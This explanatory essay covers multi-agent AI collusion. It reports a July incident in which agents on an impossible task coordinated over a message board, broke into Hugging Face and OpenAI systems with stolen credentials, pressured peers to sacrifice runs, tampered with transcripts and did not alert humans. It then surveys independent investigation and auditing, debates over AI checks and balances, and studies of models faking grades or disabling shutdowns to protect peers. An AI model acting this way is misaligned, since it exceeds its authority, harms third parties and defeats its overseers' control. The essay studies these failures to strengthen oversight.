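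Many agents had only a vague idea of how the attack would help them. JAN183411, an agent that became a leading coordinator, reasoned that even records of failed attempts might contain something new, and that it had plenty of compute left to look.

Hugging Face lost private code and had to replace stolen credentials despite this lack of malice, which may still have limited the damage. One agent found that it could restart or delete the company's running servers but didn't, because this was outside its task and ethically risky, though it kept using its stolen access to look around.

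### Coordinators, holds and vetoes

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger computing budget. PHASEONE10841 gave it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The successor reasoned that it should delegate instead of handling everything itself, and sent other agents hundreds of assignments.

Agents that took on this work often passed parts of it to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to the successor. But the successor never controlled the whole board. Its share of all assignments fell from about 20% on July 9 to about 5% by July 11, when JAN183411 and others were directing the attack.

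No one had appointed these coordinators, but they seem to have had more influence than the chief executives Anthropic appointed in its game-building experiment. The coordinators had useful information and often large budgets, and the other agents already shared their goals.

The agents also developed rules for shared work. A project could have an "owner", and agents used "HOLD" to tell others to wait, "GO" to tell them to proceed, and "VETO" to block a plan. In one case, a team depended on a shared file that only its owner was supposed to change. The file disappeared and the owner did not answer. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar situation and announced a countdown. When nobody objected, it restored the file, and the owner later thanked it.

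Other agents followed the rules only in form. One gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then treated their silence as consent. OpenAI quotes an agent complaining that others had ignored its requests to pause. The published accounts describe complaints like this but no penalties. The board therefore had rules and some checks but lacked the penalties that a full institution needs.

The rules could also help an agent set aside its doubts. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent paused because its instructions did not allow it to attack Hugging Face's systems. Another agent, which had no more right to authorise the attack than the first, posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent reasoned, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!"

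Anyone could post under any name, so the agents also had trouble knowing whose orders they were following. On July 13, one admitted that it had accidentally posted as another agent and triggered an action. Some agents then began using digital signatures. To sign messages, the sender keeps a secret key, publishes a matching public key, and adds to each message a code that only the secret key can produce. Anyone can then check the code with the public key.

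By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had published keys, and they had sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking it. Even when checked, a signature shows only that a message came from the holder of a particular key. Signatures can help an agent build a reputation, which Anthropic's agents lacked, but they do not make the agent honest or entitled to give orders.

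Some of these customs outlasted the agents that started them. A later group found the board after July 13 and took up signing too.

### Pressure to give up a run

The board could answer some of its questions about the scorer only through experiments that might ruin the participating agent's chance of passing. The successor assigned "recruiters" to find agents with little computing left and persuade them to volunteer. One agent agreed, then tried to delay. Another told the reluctant agent that it was already poisoned and had nothing to lose, that the result would save hundreds, and that it should honour its commitment. The reluctant agent reasoned that "continuity and fairness says go". It apparently went ahead, though Wijk and colleagues could not confirm this.

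Another volunteer promised to report back after its experiment, but the others never heard from it again. They waited about ten minutes, then warned everyone not to repeat the experiment.

The theory of repeated games does not explain these sacrifices. A firm in a cartel keeps to the deal because it expects future profits, but an agent about to end its run had no future on the board, so its d was effectively zero. It also faced no obvious punishment for refusing.

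An agent that thought its own chances of passing were poor might volunteer even if it cared only a little about the others. Suppose it believes that it has a 1% chance of passing, and that its experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. By volunteering, it would give up 0.01 expected passes, and the others would gain 3 in total. It would volunteer if it cared more than 1/300 as much about another agent's success as about its own.

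Some agents did reason roughly like this. One still had a large budget and worried about forfeiting its chance, but then concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another, which thought it could still pass, had proposed a risky way to learn about the scorer. It cancelled its own attempt minutes before submitting because it thought the danger to its task outweighed the benefit.

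However, the argument about being poisoned was wrong. These agents could have passed by submitting the flag they already had, so the recruiters were talking some of them out of a score they could have had.

The agents were also generous when it required less sacrifice. Wijk and colleagues did not notice agents trying to benefit from the others' work without doing their share, and the agents rarely traded favours explicitly.

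### Agents that knew, and the few that refused

The agents often recognised that they were breaking the rules. In the sample that Wijk and colleagues checked for this, none concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent admitted that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents refused to take part. One saw another agent's work on the attack, called it malicious and decided to stay away. Another, quoted by OpenAI, described the attack as "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." OpenAI also says that some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Neither account gives the total number of refusals, but they were clearly uncommon among agents on the board.

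Objections to a particular tactic could be more effective. One agent could use someone else's email account and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked the other agents on the board to consent or veto. One vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent obeyed. The agent that objected to manipulating a person appears to be the same one that found the leaked credentials and the way into Hugging Face's files.

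Wijk and colleagues also searched all the records for agents that considered alerting a human. They found between three and six, none of which did so. One thought it was not its task to report exposed credentials. Another noted that it had no user to notify and did not look for anyone else. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

In Anthropic's language dispute, by contrast, agents often asked a human to step in. They were stuck in a conflict that they wanted someone to settle, whereas the agents at OpenAI were getting help from their peers and would probably have lost it by reporting them. The models were also different, so the comparison proves little. Giving agents a clear way to report a broken task or a misbehaving peer would be simple to test. OpenAI says it is expanding training that rewards agents for identifying broken tasks,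 asking for clarification or stopping safely.

### What ended it

At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, many of the agents stopped running at the same time. By early that day, none of the eleven agents that an AI analysis had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators were still running. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process shut them down unexpectedly, but don't know what it was. The attack had also revealed little about the scorer, so the remaining agents had less reason to continue.

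Hugging Face locked those agents out on July 13. One of them guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover.

OpenAI had not yet noticed the attack. Agents then broke further into its own systems, and on July 19 they gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. An alert that day led to an investigation. On July 20, OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs, disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages, and connected their activity to the attack that Hugging Face had disclosed four days earlier. It later locked away the research model.

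The victim therefore stopped the attack a week before the agents' operator knew about it. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight, so the system may do less well on a new kind of misbehaviour.

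Detection alone would not have been enough either, because staff had let the run continue after the June 27 alert. OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### A shared goal, training or loyalty

The agents may have cooperated because they had the same goal. A general way to fool the scorer would have helped every agent whose task was impossible, and one agent's success did not reduce another's score. Unlike rival firms, which compete for limited profits, these agents could share their discoveries and lose little. A shared goal is a better explanation for why they pooled information than for why some gave up their own runs.

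OpenAI puts more weight on training. It had taught its models to delegate work and exchange information through an official tool, and believes this habit carried over to unofficial channels. Its review found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels. Training could also explain why agents accepted assignments from unfamiliar agents, since during training, messages from other agents would often have been legitimate requests.

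Other people saw the agents as something closer to a society. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, on the agents' "rational sacrifice" for the greater good. It also quotes David Rein of METR, who did not work on the report, describing a "complex mini-society of AIs". The agents wrote about their "peers" and "the collective", and helped each other without any clear benefit to themselves. But only 21 of the 100 agents in the sample gave helping others as a reason for joining the attack.

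Loyalty is also hard to distinguish from the effects of training, because a model trained to collaborate might well learn to treat other agents as colleagues. Nearly all the agents were copies of one model, so some of what looks like loyalty could be many copies reaching the same conclusion. Being copies may also explain why they understood each other's cryptic messages so easily.

The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, considers the agents' behaviour "exactly what has been predicted", including strange behaviour that nobody trained into them. OpenAI's findings count against part of this, because its training had unintentionally rewarded cheating and unauthorised communication. But nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it trained agents to recruit each other for sacrifices.

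Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, the July incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Mother Jones. The agents' abilities support that view better than their aims do. They broke into two companies' systems, but mostly to pass a test, and they rarely tried to hide from people.

The evidence is not enough to show how much each cause contributed. Cahyono could replay the review game with the same pair of agents and change one condition at a time, but Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model because OpenAI had closed off access to it. Nobody has shown what the same agents would have done if their tasks had been solvable, or if they had not been trained to collaborate.

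OpenAI found in a later test that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. The setting therefore matters a great deal, but the test provides little evidence about where the tendency came from. The available records also cover only the roughly 1,200 agents that found the board, out of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. About 700 of those 1,200 joined the attack, but the model's agents in general might have been less willing.

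collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes a similar incident, in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's wrote about 18,000 posts on a little-used German-language wiki. The agents were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it, and they used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. The people who found the posts think that this was a separate group and that its task was a timed search for information on the web, so agents may not need an impossible task to start colluding.

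## Outside investigators and auditors of AI developers

Most of what the public knows about the July incident comes from OpenAI or from three investigators whom OpenAI let in. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a more thorough kind of inquiry that METR had already proposed. AI companies would log every incident in which an agent clearly acts against people's intentions, and investigate the worst ones in depth. Outside researchers would lead or at least review those investigations.

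METR wants such an investigation to establish what the agents did, whether copies of a model colluded and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. It should also find the cause, for example a training run that rewarded the behaviour. Outside investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, they could also retrain a model without part of its data and see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects this to take weeks or months.

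### Six days and seven questions

OpenAI allowed a much smaller investigation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt agreed on its terms with OpenAI on July 29. They were to spend two days at the company, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

The investigators had seven questions to answer: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed to their behavior. The first six resemble questions METR had proposed. OpenAI asked for the seventh. That question could draw attention away from the model, but it was worth asking because impossible tasks did push agents towards cheating.

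The terms excluded METR's questions about causes, as well as whether the incident was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse. They also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident, and the agents' later break-ins into OpenAI's systems.

The investigators first saw about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search could have missed agents that only gave advice. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set, from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. Wijk and colleagues then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. If a tenth of the messages had come from agents missing from the data, about ten of the 100 would have been untraceable. They concluded that the agents in their data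 were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data but could not retrieve it themselves. OpenAI had cut off access to the research model, and said this applied to its own researchers too.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It removed some details of how the research model had been trained and used. Wijk and colleagues say that they noted any other redaction that was important to their conclusions. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, worth about $400,000 at its normal price.

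### An analyst that had taken part

The three investigators could not read all the records themselves in six days. The message board held about 1.2 million entries, and many of the 1,300 transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). The investigators therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to search the records, often with one agent managing many others, and the agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also been copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

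Greenblatt wrote that the analysis was frequently "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Wijk and colleagues checked what they could by hand, but individual messages and lines of reasoning made little sense without a lot of context, so they often had to trust the agents.

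The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with an innocent-looking description. The analysis agent did not make clear that the proposal was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

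Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5.6 Sol might have lied to them. They didn't catch it lying, but aren't confident they would have. They also worried that reading hundreds of transcripts about agents colluding could make the model more likely to collude. The risk is plausible, since the same model sometimes falsely denied accepting a secret tool in Zeng and Rudzicz's experiment. But the sympathetic summaries are a more immediate problem, because they can mislead an investigator even if the model never intends to deceive.

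As a simple precaution, investigators could hide some transcripts whose contents they already know among the rest and check how the model describes them. This would measure carelessness and bias fairly well, but it would be weaker evidence about deliberate lying, because a model might recognise the test.

The agents had also tampered with at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, by making one command look like another. All the disguises the investigators found were obvious tests of the technique, and convincing ones would have been harder to find.

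### How independent was it?

Mother Jones calls the result "not exactly a complete study" and argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what is investigated. OpenAI chose the period to be examined, agreed on the questions, supplied the evidence and could redact the findings. It will also decide whom to invite after the next incident, so investigators who want to be invited again have a reason to soften their criticism.

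The investigators disclosed most of this, including the terms, in the report itself. They credit OpenAI with sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts and making busy staff available, and Redwood Research calls the exercise "an excellent precedent". The realistic alternative in August was to have only OpenAI's account. The two accounts differ on the agents' main motive, so the investigators evidently did not just repeat what OpenAI told them. However, neither motive is much more embarrassing to the company than the other.

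Their account of what the agents did therefore deserves a good deal of trust, especially where they traced messages to transcripts themselves. They could say much less about why it happened or how likely it is to happen again, the two things a company deciding whether to work with OpenAI's agents would most want to know.

How much a developer redacts can vary from one outside review to another. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of an Anthropic report for METR, under terms that let Anthropic block publication entirely. Anthropic removed nothing. But when METR examined how fast Anthropic was developing its models, the company "redacted a lot", its co-founder Sam McCandlish said (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He accepted that the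 redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought that publishing the details would help others speed up.

### The transportation safety board

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates airline crashes whether or not the airline agrees. The law lets it enter the site, examine the wreckage and demand records. The board decides what to ask and publishes its own conclusions.

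Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967 and separated it from the Department of Transportation in a 1974 law. The department regulates airlines, so an investigator inside it might have had to blame the department's own rules. Congress funds the board. The president nominates its five members, and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. No more than three can be from the same party. The law lets the president remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. This protection is weaker in practice, since President Trump removed a member, Alvin Brown, in 2025, and Brown had to go to court to challenge it.

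The NTSB can't fine anyone or write regulations, and nobody may use its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. These limits make it easier for witnesses to be frank, since the board's conclusions can't directly cost them or their employer money.

The board still relies on the companies for expertise. An aircraft maker can send engineers to help establish the facts, though the board's staff do the analysis and its members decide on the probable cause. The RAND Corporation warned in 2000 that this arrangement creates conflicts of interest, because the same companies may later face lawsuits over the crash. Wijk and colleagues needed similar help from OpenAI's researchers to explain the data, which doesn't by itself discredit their work. The bigger difference from the board's investigations is that OpenAI could decide what they investigated and redact what they wrote.

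An NTSB for AI would need the authority to have a model preserved, and to run it under guard, when outsiders can't otherwise get access to it. Crash investigators rarely have to use such powers because other aircraft of the same type are usually available for tests, but OpenAI's research model was not available. The AI investigators would also need time, since NTSB investigations often take one to two years and even the flash crash report took nearly five months.

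### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Auditors come at regular intervals, unlike accident investigators, who arrive after something has gone wrong. The company being audited usually hires and pays its auditor, so an auditor that reports bad news may lose the client to a more lenient competitor.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested how much this matters in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The Indian state of Gujarat required many factories to choose and pay an approved auditor for a yearly pollution audit. For two years, the researchers put about half of 473 factories under different rules and left the rest under the old ones.

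The new rules assigned an auditor to each factory at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements soon after the auditor's visit. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. The auditors already had the skill to measure correctly, but the new rules gave them a reason to, and auditors working under those rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. In response, the factories cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

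Because the new rules came as a package, the experiment can't show exactly how much each contributed. AI developers could adopt some of them more easily than others. A central fund is fairly simple, and Anthropic says that money for evaluators should eventually come from "pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Random assignment is harder because it requires many qualified auditors, and only a few organisations can currently assess the most advanced models. A developer will also resist giving its secrets to an auditor chosen at random.

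A second team can re-check an audit if the transcripts survive. But while Gujarat's inspectors measured smoke against a legal limit, there is no agreed limit for how readily a group of agents may collude, so two honest teams could reach different conclusions.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Such "embedded evaluators" could study a model during training, not just after it is finished, and talk to the people who make decisions about it.

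Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic writes that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and concedes that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

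On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers signed a letter saying that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they evaluate. Accenture seems not to meet that standard. It is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's fees, but so were many of the accounting firms that have been lenient with an important client.

In October, Anthropic began giving a team from METR, an outside evaluator, employee-like access, and METR will publish its assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Such doubts will be hard to remove because few people understand AI models well without having worked alongside their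 developers.

On November 16, OpenAI announced four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Transluce, a research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them.

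Apollo's terms with OpenAI give it far less access than an employee has. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could prove it another way. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove material because it is confidential, but not just because it is unflattering.

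In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She says talking to employees helps evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

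The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms don't meet Altman's promise. That seems right, but the terms are an improvement on the six days in August because the assessors can examine a model while OpenAI can still change it.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the outsiders | Who pays them | What limits the company's influence |
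|---|---|---|---|
| July investigation | OpenAI, by agreement with METR and Redwood | Not OpenAI, apart from free use of its model | Investigators may describe the terms |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Little that is public so far |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Not Anthropic | METR publishes its assessments |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI | Not OpenAI | METR sets its own priorities within one training run |
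| NTSB | President and Senate choose the board | Congress | Legal power to demand evidence and publish |
| Gujarat's new rules | A random draw | A central fund | Re-checks by other technicians |

Because all the AI arrangements are voluntary, the developer can also decline to renew them. This is a milder power than dismissing an auditor partway through, but it puts much the same pressure on the auditor.

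The published aims mostly concern what a model does rather than what happens between agents. METR's assessment of the training run could cover both. In May, two months before the attack, an evaluator with access to OpenAI's training records might have found the agents' first notes to each other.

### The White House accord and the states

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Tom's Guide points out that this oversight is voluntary and lets the companies control much of what outsiders see. OpenAI says its four new assessments support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company can choose its assessors, negotiate their access and cite the resulting assessment as evidence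 that it kept its promise.

The accord also may not outlast the administration that arranged it. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully*, written before the accord, notes that in its first week President Trump's administration cancelled President Biden's executive order on AI, and argues for putting oversight into law.

Public authorities can already force companies to hand over some evidence. The Federal Trade Commission has begun investigating the industry, and California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". But these cases are about whether a company broke the law, and staff who fear their words will end up in court may tell a prosecutor less than they would tell a safety investigator.

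Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, and California's AB 1405 provides for a public registry of AI auditors. A 2025 version of the California bill would require auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out an audit that state law requires, and would let anyone report an auditor's misconduct. Mandatory audits would be a clear advance on the accord.

However, Gujarat already required yearly audits by approved auditors when those auditors were failing to report most of the factories over the pollution limit. AI auditors have the same reason to be lenient if developers can choose them from a registry, pay them directly and replace them the next year. Illinois and California could adopt the rest of Gujarat's reform by having the state assign the auditor, collect the fee from the developer and pay a second team to repeat part of the audit.

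The scope of an audit matters as much as who pays for it. An auditor who tested OpenAI's agents one at a time would have seen how well each could break into software, but not what 1,200 of them would do once they could exchange messages. To learn that, the auditor would have to test many agents together and inspect the systems they share, including routine ones like the package store.

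## The proposal to set rival AI systems to check one another

The investigators of the July incident couldn't read all the records themselves, so they had AI agents do much of the reading. People will probably need this kind of help more often as AI systems do longer work that is harder to follow. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* (Karnofsky, 2022) suggested extending it by having AI systems criticise and supervise each other. Under this proposal, no single system would have to be safe, as long as the whole arrangement protected human interests.

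Karnofsky, who then helped run the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, called this "AI checks and balances". The phrase comes from the separation of powers. In the United States, Congress passes laws, the president can veto them and the courts can strike them down. James Madison argued in 1788 that such a system must give each branch the means and a motive to resist the others, because nobody can count on officials being good.

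In Karnofsky's example, an AI system with aims of its own might notice a security weakness in a company's software and keep quiet in case it can use the weakness later. A second system that earns rewards only for finding and fixing weaknesses gains nothing by keeping quiet. If several such systems compete, and each does well only by finding what the others missed, keeping quiet is even riskier because a rival may report the weakness first.

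AI systems could also criticise each other's plans, examine each other's internal workings and carry out random audits. An audited system might earn rewards for answers that people rate highly, while its auditor earns them for showing that a highly rated answer is misleading.

Karnofsky saw two ways the proposal could fail. The AI systems might coordinate against people, with auditors staying silent about the most serious problems, or their disputes might become too hard for people to judge. He compared the human referee to an eight-year-old who owns a huge company and hears one adult accuse another of deceiving the child.

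### Drexler's conditions

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks good design can prevent collusion. He made the case in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025) restates it. He disputes the view that highly capable AI systems will inevitably collude, making it pointless to use one to check another. He argues that several conditions make collusion harder.

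Collusion is harder to sustain among many systems when any of them can expose the others. Suppose 20 AI critics examine a dangerous plan, and each independently has a 20% chance of reporting it. The chance that all of them stay silent is 0.8^20, or about 1%, compared with 80% for a single critic. The repeated-game condition gives a similar result, since 20 equal firms need a discount factor d of at least 0.95 to sustain a cartel, while two firms need only 0.5.

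Adding more AI systems helps prevent collusion only if a single defector can ruin the scheme. In an online discussion of Drexler's argument, a reader objected that dictators keep their inner circles small because a plotter in a large circle can more easily find enough allies for a coup. A cover-up differs from a coup because it needs everyone's cooperation, not just a critical mass. Each AI critic should therefore be able to raise the alarm without the others' support.

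Drexler also wants the systems to differ in their design, training and information. If a critic can't predict whether an unfamiliar critic will report a problem, it takes a risk by hiding that problem. Each system should be given only the information its task requires. One that checks the arithmetic in a bridge design doesn't need to be told who proposed the bridge.

The rival systems should also have conflicting roles. If one system is rewarded when its proposals win approval and another is rewarded for finding faults in them, the second has to give up rewards to help the first. Limiting contact between them makes it hard to arrange compensation for that loss. For example, a critic that can send its report only to a person has no way to negotiate with the system it is judging.

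Finally, the systems should have no shared history or future. A cartel member keeps to the deal partly because its partners will remember if it cheats. A system that forgets each question after answering it can't return a favour or punish cheating. When Calvano and colleagues removed their pricing programs' memory, collusion almost disappeared.

In the organisation Drexler imagines, AI systems compete to propose plans, people choose between the plans with advice from other AI systems, specialised agents carry out the steps, and further systems monitor the work and report to people. He thinks designers would want most of his conditions anyway. That is plausible for rival proposals and tough critics, but less so for limits on memory and on contact between agents. Many companies want agents that remember earlier work and message each other, and OpenAI had trained its research model to collaborate.

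### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, rejected Drexler's argument. He thought it arrogant to expect people to stop 20 systems far more intelligent than themselves from cooperating if all 20 could do better that way. Each system could estimate how likely the others were to cooperate, and cooperate if the chance was high enough.

This might work even without messages or a shared past. Suppose two critics each gain 3 if both stay silent and 1 if both report a problem. If only one reports, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. Each critic gains more by reporting, whatever the other does. But a critic might treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar system will choose. If the chance that they choose alike is s, the average payoffs are

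silence: 3s

reporting: s + 4(1 − s).

Silence is the better choice when s is above two-thirds. The value of s could be close to 1 for two copies of a model, but it might be about 0.5 for two very different systems, which would make reporting the better choice. Differences between systems may therefore matter more than limits on contact or memory. Nobody knows whether advanced AI would reason this way. Anthropic's agents all betrayed each other in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, even though they were copies of one model.

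Drexler replied that his opponents were claiming that collusion would happen in every arrangement, so he needed only one counterexample. He is right about the logic, but as another participant pointed out, developers have to choose the approaches most likely to work. A company needs to know whether collusion is unlikely in the arrangement it can afford to build.

Yudkowsky did not claim to have a proof. He accepted that some possible group of 20 superintelligent systems would fail to cooperate, but doubted that current training methods would produce a useful one. He also accepted that people might be able to keep fairly weak systems from cooperating, and asked what those systems could achieve before someone built stronger ones. Drexler thought the weaker systems could design defences and test them in simulated attacks, leaving little for stronger systems to damage later. By then the two disagreed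 more about how much time there would be than about collusion.

Yudkowsky also objected that AI systems meant to catch each other's lies have to become good at thinking about lies. He thought it safer to build one system that works on a single engineering problem and never thinks about people or other AI systems. That may make sense for a secret research project, but it doesn't help a company whose agents already deal with customers and other companies' agents.

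### Two systems or a large group

Another researcher agreed with Yudkowsky that when two systems debate each other without constraints, their chance of colluding probably approaches certainty as they become more capable. But the researcher agreed with Drexler that a large and carefully designed group of systems could make collusion very unlikely.

The same researcher favoured methods in which an AI system's cleverness affects how quickly an answer arrives but not whether it is correct. For example, AI systems could suggest how to prove a theorem while a simple program checks every step. If the systems colluded, they might delay the proof, but they couldn't get a false one accepted. This suits mathematics and some kinds of software, but no simple program can check whether a business plan is misleading.

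A large group also gives less protection if its members share a weakness. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the 20 critics' shared training makes them all stay silent. The chance that nobody reports the dangerous plan then rises from about 1% to 11%, and adding critics cannot bring it below 10%. Drexler accepts that copies may collude, and says that for some purposes designers should treat any number of copies as a single source of information.

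### Doubts about penalties and referees

In a more detailed version of his plan, Karnofsky suggested that even a slightly higher chance of being caught could make deception much less worthwhile. Two critics replied that the auditor would also have to avoid accusing honest systems.

Suppose an honest answer earns 1 point and a deceptive answer that nobody notices earns 2. Any answer that the auditor flags as deceptive costs the system F points. If the auditor flags deceptive answers with probability q and honest ones with probability f, the average rewards are

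deceptive answer: 2(1 − q) − qF

honest answer: (1 − f) − fF.

| Deceptive answers flagged | Honest answers flagged | Penalty needed to make honesty pay more | Average reward for honesty at that penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | Any | 1 |
| 5% | 0% | More than 18 | 1 |
| 5% | 1% | More than about 23 | 0.76 |
| 5% | 4% | More than 94 | −2.8 |
| 5% | 5% | No penalty is enough | None |

An auditor that catches few lies can still deter them if it almost never makes a false accusation. If it flags 4% of honest answers, however, the penalty needed to deter lying is so large that an honest system would do better to stop answering. Designers could also set the penalty far too low because they misjudge the auditor, for example by believing that it catches half of all lies when it catches one in twenty. The calculation also assumes that the system acts to increase its reward, which training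 may not ensure.

The two critics also doubted that people could judge disputes between AI systems well. The theory behind such debates assumes a judge who reasons perfectly, but a dishonest debater can often make an argument whose fatal error is very hard to find. Karnofsky points to a study in which an AI system's critiques of its own answers helped people rate the answers more accurately. His critics were less impressed by an experiment in which AI critiques helped people find more flaws in summaries. A critic may find flaws in every summary, and they saw no evidence that the critiques also helped people tell good summaries from bad ones.

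The two critics also estimated the chance that a company in the situation Karnofsky describes would avoid an AI-caused catastrophe. One said 25% and the other 56%, although they had worked through the arguments together.

A third critic objected that human institutions already supervise their members, limit their power and have them check each other, yet risks to humanity's survival have kept growing. That is a reason to doubt such checks are enough, but the risks might have grown faster without them. Some checks on AI also have no human equivalent. An auditor can restart a system from a saved point, change one condition and see whether it behaves differently, as Cahyono did with the agents in the review game.

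### Models that shield other models

An AI auditor is useful only if it reports what it finds. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from six developers and found that all of them sometimes protected another AI model from being shut down, although nobody had told them to.

*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes experiments set at a fictional company. The model under test had to grade another agent's work or manage the files that contained it, and doing the job properly would lead to the other agent's shutdown. The model learned from company documents how well the two had worked together.

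Some models gave a failing agent a passing score. Others disabled the shutdown or copied the agent's files to another server. Some graded honestly when they thought people were watching, but not otherwise. In 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash prevented the shutdown of an agent it had a good history with. Models also protected agents that had been uncooperative, though less often.

Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the other agent deserved an appeal. An open refusal also obstructs the operator, but it does less harm than a false score because the operator knows about it and can find another judge.

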